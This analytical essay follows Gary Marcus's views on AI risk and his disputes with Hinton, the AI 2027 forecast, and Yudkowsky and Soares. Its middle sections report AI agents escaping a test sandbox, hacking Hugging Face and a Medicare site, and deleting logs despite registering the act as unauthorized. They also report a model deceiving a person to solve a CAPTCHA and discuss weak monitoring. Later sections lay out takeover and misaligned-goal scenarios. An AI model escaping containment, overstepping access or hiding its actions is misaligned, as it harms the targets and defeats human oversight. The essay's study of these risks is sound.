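# Gary Marcus on extinction risk from AI, and the disputes with those who warn of it

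## What Marcus holds about the risks of AI

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a persistent critic of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Jammot (2023) reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, an interview for the news agency AFP, that he wrote his first AI program, a Latin-to-English translator, in high school. After years of studying child psychology, he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. GBH's *Gary Marcus*, a short author profile, lists a second company, Robust.AI. In May 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a US Senate hearing and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI. He writes a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, often several times a week.

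Much of that writing concerns people who think AI may kill everyone, and the argument with them uses some specialised terms. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, though this dispute is mostly about extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, but definitions vary, and some of the disagreement comes from those differences. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict text and then to follow instructions. Marcus considers LLMs neither AGI nor superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making a system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend.

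Marcus thinks AI is dangerous, but he expects the danger to come sooner, and from less intelligent machines, than writers on extinction do. He finds most of their scenarios weak, though he grants that later machines may be very hard to control. These views have put him at odds with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, over how soon human-level AI will come, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose bestseller argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He has also quarrelled with effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and funds much of the work on extinction risk.

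### "AI risk ≠ AGI risk"

In March 2023 Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Marcus shared the remark approvingly, and people who knew him as an LLM sceptic asked on Twitter what he now believed. Marcus answered in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but he denied that this made them harmless.

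Marcus argues that AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Much of the literature, he observed, equates the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligent machines beyond human control, which implies that anyone who thinks such machines are far away has little to worry about. He points out that humans of no more than above-average intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that what mattered was often how much power they had, which in practice tends to mean what they had access to. A great deal of access can make up for very little intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

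In early 2023, the start-up Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool, despite the models' known tendency to make things up. OpenAI had recently observed that a language model could trick a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep bots out. Marcus wrote that language models had posed little problem while they were a laboratory curiosity, but now criminals knew about them and developers were connecting them to the outside world. He called the resulting danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software that is very widely deployed, both in how many people use it and in how much the software itself can reach.

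Marcus also worries about people misusing AI. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just published a report on the criminal uses of LLMs. It expected LLMs to make phishing faster, more convincing and much more widespread, to help criminals win victims' trust by imitating particular people's style, and to give terrorists some help with propaganda and with information on matters such as financing. Marcus went further. He wrote that terrorists aided by LLMs, and perhaps by a flood of machine-made propaganda, might set off a nuclear war or deliberately release a disease worse than Covid-19, and that very many people could die even if humanity survived.

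This is the weakest part of the argument. Marcus does not explain how better phishing would bring anyone closer to getting a warhead or a pathogen, and he would soon criticize the extinction scenarios for the same lack of concreteness. He was somewhat more concrete in June, when he told Jammot that someone might use AI to manipulate markets, the victims might wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate to nuclear war. Each step is uncertain, but none requires a machine with its own goals.

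How likely was any of it? "We have no earthly idea," Marcus wrote. His tweet about Hinton had contained the figure of 1%, and he took care to call that a thought experiment. The difference matters because people in this field often state a p(doom), meaning their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone who gives an estimate asserts that the number is about right. Someone who runs a thought experiment supposes a number and asks what would follow. All that Marcus asserted about the real probability in March 2023 was that it is not zero. (The 3% he gave in July 2025 was an estimate.)

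This near-term worry and Hinton's are both about control. Hinton feared losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus did not know when such machines would arrive, but he pointed out that nobody had much control over the existing ones either. He proposed treating LLMs as a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be even harder to manage. On this view, work on present harms is also practice for future ones, and a society that fails to manage LLMs has reason to doubt that it could manage their successors.

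When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers, Marcus thought the ranking was a red herring. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but he argued that we should still work on sepsis and keep seat-belt laws. He added that AI may worsen several of the other dangers, including pandemics and rogue missile launches, so it can't be ranked independently of them.

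The sepsis analogy works well against anyone who thinks that only the biggest risk deserves attention. It is less helpful on how much attention each risk should get, since a senator who spends the afternoon on extinction is not spending it on fraud. Marcus has not stuck to the analogy, either. In 2023 he wrote that criticizing people for focusing on the "wrong risks" was not helping anybody. But in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that the human species might not be here in five years, Marcus faulted him in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026) for saying too little about current harms. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse, chiefly by enriching the AI companies. If that is true, the two kinds of worry do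 compete, and Marcus needs to qualify the analogy, which he has not done.

### The letter he signed and the statement he did not

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in the same month as the essay. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Marcus and Elon Musk, signed it. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" (quoted by Goudarzi, 2023, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). A person who feared either extinction or fraud could have signed the letter.

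A one-sentence statement at the end of May left no such room. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed it, but Marcus did not.

He told Jammot that he was not much concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He was bothered that companies were building systems they could not control very well, which carried many risks, though perhaps not literally existential ones. In the short term he feared for democracy. Convincing fake photographs and videos were becoming cheap to make, and he expected elections to go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation. He also asked why the signers who were building general AI themselves were working on it at all if they really thought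 it might end humanity.

That is a fair question about their conduct, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk, since an executive can be inconsistent and still be right. The complaint about concreteness is stronger, though provisional, because Marcus was judging the scenarios available in 2023 and a better one could in principle change his mind.

### From chatbots to agents

In December 2025, Marcus was still calling LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. He told an audience at an Axios conference that they are not AGI but let people think about what a world with AGI would be like. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* also reports his stronger claim that "you can't really align them". He said that LLMs hallucinate even when told not to, and may harm people despite instructions not to. He attributed this to their lack of world models, meaning internal representations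 of how things in the world work.

In 2023 Marcus had written only that people lacked control over current AI, which left open that engineers might gain it. By the end of 2025 he blamed the technology itself, which would mean that safety requires something other than a better LLM. This claim is hard to assess. No instruction guarantees what an LLM will do, but failures can become rarer, and a low enough rate might be acceptable for many uses. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus acknowledged an argument that things are improving, though he was discussing whether reliability would rise fast enough to justify the money invested.

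By then the main worry had shifted from chatbots to agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, often by writing and running code. Marcus had anticipated some of this in a 2023 interview with CTech, an Israeli technology news site. He predicted more cybercrime, deaths from medical misinformation, and security holes from AutoGPT, an early system in which one bot has another write code without understanding security.

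In August 2026, reports emerged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI platform, in a coordinated attack. Some tried to delete records of their actions. Brangham and Norris asked Marcus about the case in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, a PBS segment of 31 August. He read out a line from the agents' logs in which a system described its attack as "arguably unauthorized". He said that any competent monitor should have caught that, and that OpenAI's monitoring was very weak.

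The following month, it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The site holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach. The damage seems to have been slight. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he warned that the breach might extend to other government systems (The Queenslander, *'Unacceptable': OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026). Emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays in Canberra too.

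In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus lists agents that break into other people's systems alongside deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October". He concedes that the effects on employment have been milder than some expected. He is writing as an advocate, and he gives no figures for most of these harms. In 2023 he told CTech to expect stock market crashes as people made AI systems do bad things. AI shares did fall steeply in November 2026, but investors were worrying about financing and returns on AI spending, which is not the cause he predicted.

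These events are good evidence that AI can do real harm without being superintelligent. They are not evidence that present systems can kill on a large scale, and Marcus does not claim that they are. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (September 2026), he was sure that bad actors would use AI against poorly protected infrastructure and to swindle people, but not at all sure that AI would ever attack humans on its own, or get far if it did. He called misuse on the scale of Covid-19 "perhaps a legitimate worry". He cited estimates that Covid-19 killed between 19 and 36 million people, and noted that a nuclear war would kill about ten times as many.

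### Stricter remedies

The incidents changed his policy demands more than his beliefs. In 2024, GeekWire reported, he told a Seattle audience that he wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new AI that carries considerable risk. After the Hugging Face attack, he told Brangham that companies should have to follow best practices that evolve over time, as financial firms do, and should face criminal liability when they ignore those practices and cause harm. When commentators on the right took up liability as a substitute for regulation, Marcus replied in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that liability is pointless without the right rules.

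Marcus flatly rejected leaving safety to the companies. He cited GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that seems to have taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that OpenAI released it even though it is harder to monitor than its predecessor. He repeated the point on television in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), on the day that technology executives met President Trump. A week later, in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reported his warning on Fox Business that AI will cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks are also insufficient. This is blunter than his Axios interview ten months earlier, where he spoke of models that "potentially" do harm, although Moriarty's headline uses the milder "could".

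On 10 October, after reports of a fairly serious incident with Anthropic's agents, Marcus argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that the government should take such agents off the market until their makers can fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes. He treats the problem as a product defect, which regulators can act on without a theory of the agents' goals. The demand is still drastic, and he makes it even though he thinks the extinction scenarios are weak.

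### Does "mediocre" still fit?

The label suits a chatbot that makes up an answer, because the software fails at what the user asked it to do. It fits the Hugging Face agents poorly, because they were in testing, not in wide use, and they did well at something difficult that nobody had asked for. Other agents from the same company have done work that was not mediocre. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

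Marcus accepts part of this. He told Brangham that the systems are "getting stronger and more powerful", since developers now run them in loops until they get a thing right. But he also called them "fundamentally not actually that smart" and said they cannot understand an instruction not to steal credentials. The log he read out seems to conflict with this diagnosis, because an agent that labels its own attack "arguably unauthorized" has registered the limit in some form, and it carried on anyway. Marcus can reply that producing the right sentence is not the same as understanding it. But Hugging Face was hacked either way, and if the problem is what the agents do with a limit they have registered, better understanding alone will not fix it.

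Marcus's 2023 argument holds up better than its name, because it rested on access and weak control, neither of which requires the machine to be stupid. More capable machines make poor control more dangerous, so his near-term worry is now closer to Hinton's than it was when he wrote the essay. They still disagree about timing. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, now or any time soon, and he expects superintelligence only "eventually", with the timing depending on his view of what LLMs can become.

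## How near is human-level AI? The disputes with Hinton and AI 2027

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Marcus admitted in *AI risks, short-term and long* that the two were not known for getting along, but said he had sent Hinton a word of appreciation. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus agreed with "every word" of what Hinton had just told the *New York Times* about misinformation, misuse and machines that learn unexpected behaviour.

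Marcus also listed his differences with Hinton. Marcus loves symbols, the explicit units that a program manipulates by rules, and Hinton hates them. Marcus disagrees with Hinton's view that neural networks understand the world. He also says Hinton "probably" thinks AGI is closer than he does himself.

The disagreement about whether chatbots understand what they say leads to one about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. If a network trained on text already understands what it is saying, bigger networks and more training may be enough for AGI, and the machines Hinton fears may be near. But if it only imitates understanding, somebody has to invent something else first, and nobody knows how long that will take.

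### Do language models understand anything?

When the *New Statesman* asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his view of the risk, he named Yann LeCun, a fellow neural-network pioneer who thinks that view is rubbish. Hinton said the disagreement came down entirely to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and that he thinks it does (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, 2023). He granted that ChatGPT fails to understand some aspects of the world it describes. But he rejected LeCun's view that understanding requires acting on the world physically, which he called "awfully tough on astrophysicists", since they can't act on black holes.

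Hinton's case that language models understand starts from how a network represents a word. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he explained that a symbol's only property is that it is either the same as another symbol or different from it. A language model instead converts the word "cat" into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures how cats resemble and differ from other things. The network learns these relations because they help it predict text, and Hinton has argued that nothing could predict the next word well, across every kind of sentence, without understanding the sentences. His argument requires only that the vectors do the job that understanding does in people, not that the network work like a brain. "These things do understand," he told CBS in October 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*, and for that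 reason he thought people needed to think hard about what comes next.

In a talk in Toronto, apparently that same month, Hinton said Marcus denies that neural networks understand anything because "he doesn't understand how they work". He argued that networks can't be pasting together text from the web, because they store no text, only weights, the numerical strengths of their connections. He added that people, like neural networks, make things up all the time, and gave Marcus's account of neural networks as an example.

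Marcus replied to Hinton in early 2024 with *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. ChatGPT had once generated the false claim that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. An illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and Marcus guessed that the model had mixed up details about the two men. He argued that people forget where they put their car keys but rarely invent a pet, and that cognitive psychologists know similar errors can have quite different causes. He also said that he had always meant "pastiche" as an analogy, but that networks can reproduce long passages nearly word for word. The *New York Times* had included about a hundred examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

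Marcus is right that weights can, in effect, hold text, and Hinton was too quick to deny it. But a system can memorise some passages and still generalise elsewhere, as students do, so the lawsuit doesn't settle whether a model understands sentences it has never seen. Marcus allows that one might credit LLMs with "some shallow level" of understanding, so the two men disagree about how deep that understanding goes.

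Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis explained what they meant by depth in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They would start with systems that can represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people. They would then add reasoning that copes with uncertain and incomplete knowledge, connect it to perception and language, and only then build a learner that, like a child, uses what it knows to learn more. Developers of LLMs instead start by training them to approximate text and hope that the rest will emerge. Marcus thinks that more data improves the approximation but leaves it unreliable and unable to check its own facts, so he doubts that LLMs will become AGI. In a later interview, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

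Marcus and Davis propose a way to build a machine with deep understanding, but they don't say how to recognise such understanding in a machine built another way. Hinton's vectors don't establish deep understanding either, since a useful representation of cats could still be shallow. Forecasts with dates are easier to check than claims about understanding.

### What AI 2027 forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo had published a similar exercise in 2021 that anticipated much of the chatbot era. He then worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

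In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025. Agent-1 is good at many things but "great at helping with AI research", and each agent speeds up the work on the next. Agent-2, in January 2027, never stops learning. About three months later, Agent-3 thinks in a richer medium than written text. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research better than any human, at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-5 follows in 2028 and is far beyond human geniuses in every field. AI 2027 has two endings. In the one where nobody slows down, humanity is gone by 2035, apart from stored genomes and brain scans, and the AI keeps bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

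*AI 2027* was based on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Its team wrote the story period by period, scrapped the result and did it again. They also published research supplements. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for superintelligence, but that his median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, had already slipped to 2028. Other team members, Alexander said, had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with roughly a one in five chance that things would go at least that quickly.

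### Marcus's objections

Marcus replied to *AI 2027* in May 2025 with *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He considered *AI 2027* more a thriller than a forecast, despite its graphs. He liked what he took to be its aim, to scare people into action, but thought its authors were speeding up the race they feared.

Marcus's main complaint is that AI 2027 doesn't explain how one agent leads to the next. Agent-2 improves because its copies, running in huge data centres, produce synthetic (machine-made) training data. Marcus points out that this works for mathematics and code, where a developer can generate problems and check the answers. Nobody knows how to do the same for the effects of a 30% tariff or a drone war between India and Pakistan. Developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for nearly a decade and still hadn't solved driving. This is his best objection, and forecasters with much shorter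 timelines than his take it seriously.

Marcus is less fair to Agent-3. He compares its breakthroughs, "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification", to the positronic brain in *Star Trek*. But both were research ideas before *AI 2027* used them, and both have a specific mechanism. Neuralese recurrence means feeding a model's internal vectors back into it, so that it doesn't have to put every intermediate thought into words. Iterated distillation and amplification means letting a model think for longer to get better answers, training it to produce those answers quickly, and repeating. *AI 2027* doesn't give a strong reason to expect these methods to pay off in three months.

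Marcus also accuses them of ignoring the field's history of missed promises. People said in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that hallucinations would be gone within months. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus had earlier offered to bet against Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. That date passed without such a machine. This history is a good reason to add time to any forecast, but a weaker reason to add decades, because a list of failures leaves out the forecasts that came true, such as Kokotajlo's from 2021.

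Marcus found the appendix on superhuman coding thoughtful. Of the three forecasters it reports (one of them a team), only one was even 50% confident of superhuman coding by 2027, and all allowed that it might come much later, perhaps after 2050. Besides superhuman coding, the scenario requires machines to acquire drives of their own and choose to act against people. Marcus is right about this, but the authors had already said that their medians were later. His real objection is to the presentation, which made the fast case much more memorable than the uncertainty around it.

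### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus also put a number on the story. He supposed that it had eight critical conditions, such as solving reliability, inventing neuralese recurrence and particular political choices, and gave each a chance of 5%, which he called generous, perhaps to the point of being ridiculous. For simplicity he made them statistically independent, so that whether one comes true has no effect on the chance of another. The chance that all eight come true is then their product:

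0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about one in 26 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of the story's ending coming true within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

The multiplication is correct. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, as other inputs show.

| Chance of each condition | Chance of all eight, if independent |
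|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0000000039% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Raising the probability of each of the eight conditions from 5% to 50% makes the result 100 million times larger. Marcus never lists the conditions or argues for putting each at 5%.

Independence is the bigger problem. The general rule is to multiply conditional probabilities:

P(A₁ and … and A₈) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₈ | A₁, …, A₇)

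Here P(A₂ | A₁) means the chance of A₂ given that A₁ has already happened. The conditions in AI 2027 depend on one another by design, because agents that are great at AI research make the later breakthroughs more likely. Suppose such agents have only a 5% chance of arriving on time, as Marcus supposed, but each of the other seven conditions has an 80% chance once everything before it has happened. The product is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is some 270 million times Marcus's figure. Dependence can also lower the probability, since a frightening Agent-3 might lead governments to stop the project. Either way, Marcus can't assume for simplicity that the conditions are independent and still draw his conclusion.

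Yudkowsky had described this kind of error years earlier, in an essay on the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, for a total of about 2%. Yudkowsky argues that people who split an event into stages fail to imagine properly that all the earlier stages have already happened, avoid probabilities like 95%, and forget that other routes lead to the same outcome. Trump won the nomination, but that doesn't prove Silver wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Splitting an event into stages is a sound method if the forecaster honestly estimates each stage's probability given that the earlier ones have happened, but Marcus didn't take the earlier stages into account at all.

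The neglected routes matter most for extinction. Marcus cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's puzzle about Linda, whom many people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although adding a detail cannot make a description more probable. The same applies to the details in AI 2027, as its co-author Eli Lifland accepts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific hypothesis is valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely". The total risk of extinction includes every route, even those in which Agent-2 arrives four years late or works differently.

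Marcus partly concedes this, writing that if one of the longshots fails to arrive on time, the timetable moves back, and a delayed catastrophe is still a catastrophe. He highly doubts AGI will arrive in three years but "can't absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10". Two months later he put his own p(doom) at 3%, about 770 million times the product of the probabilities in his lottery-ticket comparison. The two numbers are compatible only because the smaller one is for a single detailed scenario, while p(doom) covers any route to catastrophe.

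### How the forecasts have fared

Marcus predicted that reliable agents that "truly advance AI research" were unlikely by the end of 2025, and he seems to have been right. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted. In September 2025, Anthropic employees who used the company's coding tool heavily reported that AI made them about 1.25 times as fast at coding, a useful but modest gain.

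Marcus also wrongly expected such agents to remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that their work had sped up fourfold, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo used a figure of two in August, when the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in AI 2027. AI 2027 was wrong about how much the public would care about AI, and about China, which had not pooled its AI companies' efforts as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. But at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace, events would arrive months late, whereas Marcus had said that the scenario was almost certainly off "by years if not decades".

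A larger surprise came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think AI will likely reach the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone in 2027, when a company would rather keep its AIs than the best human research team. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down.

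These forecasts have shifted a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing each change, but such a recent shift is a reason to be cautious about the latest figure.

Others who take the evidence seriously are more cautious. Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to an AI that beats experts at everything may depend on data from other fields, which is close to what Marcus said about tariffs and drones. Lifland had also listed data as a possible bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher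 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil counts as the sceptic even though he gives a 20% chance within about two years, which shows how far the argument has moved since Marcus wrote.

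The mathematics of 2026 is even harder to reconcile with his view. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, there is now a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. It originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. More proofs quickly followed, some from Google. Cutting and pasting, even in a loose sense, can't produce a proof that nobody has written before, and it is hard to call the understanding behind such a proof superficial.

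Marcus could reply that mathematics and code are where he said synthetic data would work, so success there doesn't show that AI will also succeed with tariffs. He could add that Lean is a symbolic system, and that a network proposing steps while a symbolic checker rejects the bad ones looks more like the hybrid he has wanted than the pure network Hinton prefers. He could then claim he was right about the architecture, but he would have to give up his timetable.

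Marcus's claim of diminishing returns also looks weaker, since METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests acceleration rather than a plateau. But Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, the returns on each unit of computing power could still be shrinking.

Marcus still has a case on reliability, and one of the forecasters he disagrees with partly supports it. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that problems with "epistemics and alignment" would delay fully automated coding. This means, roughly, whether a model's conclusions can be trusted and whether it does what people want. He added that such problems had already reduced the speed-up programmers get from AI. Even so, he gave fully automated coding a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

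Marcus hasn't changed his conclusion. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that in December 2026 he told a summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. He may well be right, and Erdil and Tadepalli would probably agree with him about 2027, but neither thinks that this leaves decades to prepare.

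### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet for money with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by then.

Some of the ten tasks are things ordinary adults do, such as following the plot of a new film or novel and picking up an unfamiliar video game. Others require professional skill: writing accurate short biographies, legal briefs without invented cases, and 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. One is translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Both men agreed that an AI doing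 eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet, Brundage's side would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage only a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

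The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide it. Brundage needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, because the other seven are not enough to win. The proofs of 2026 make the Nobel task his most likely route. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much human involvement counts as "little".

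## Would superintelligence kill everyone? The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Marcus joined Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2023 for a round table hosted by Coleman Hughes. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Marcus reviewed for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised his newsletter readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, and the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth lay in between.

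Marcus reprinted parts of the review a year later, in his September 2026 post about Jacob Coxon's warning, because he presumed that Coxon was relying on a similar argument. In that post, Marcus praised the book as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of how AI might extinguish humanity "weak" and unconvincing.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present techniques and understanding. They don't claim this about existing AI. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a little stronger than their view. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a miracle cure is technically possible.

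Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, and he doubts that training alone can align it. He disagrees mainly about what would happen next.

### Can anyone build it?

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence will come at some point, but they don't forecast a date. Kraus (2025) gives their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for Lawfare: AI companies are trying to build it and stand to profit, AI may speed up its own development, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below human ones.

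Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, make much the same case in *The Problem*, a MIRI essay written independently of the book. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but engineers can connect more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Starting from scratch, the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to become better than any human at the board game Go, without studying human games.

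Go is an easy case because the rules determine who won, which is the reason Marcus gave when discussing synthetic data. But slower progress in other areas could still lead to superintelligence.

The kind of AI that becomes superintelligent matters more. The book's thesis covers machines built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and Marcus thinks LLMs are the wrong technique. The superintelligence he expects might therefore fall outside the thesis, and it might be easier to inspect and correct if it relied on explicit symbols. But the hybrid systems he favours would still contain trained networks, which would be as hard to interpret as today's.

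### Would it have the aims its makers want?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". An algorithm adjusts a network's billions of weights using trillions of words of text until the system performs well. The engineers can look at every weight and still not know what the system will do, much as parents can't work out a child's behaviour from its DNA.

They also argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks amounts to training it to want things. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object to this step. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, which was recorded but never released. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he was offering "little more than level-1 arguments", meaning those that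 come to mind first and already have standard replies.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with Stockfish, a chess engine. Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it protects its queen, changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, and keeps playing to win. They use "wanting" to mean only this kind of behavior. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks in the real world require the same persistence, and that companies will build it into their systems because it is useful.

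An AI may end up wanting the wrong things. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up craving sugar and fat, which were good guides to nutrition only until junk food existed. Similarly, developers might reward an AI for being helpful and get one whose aims make it helpful only in the situations it met during training. Developers can correct a chatbot after it fails, but MIRI doubts that they would get a second chance with a superintelligence.

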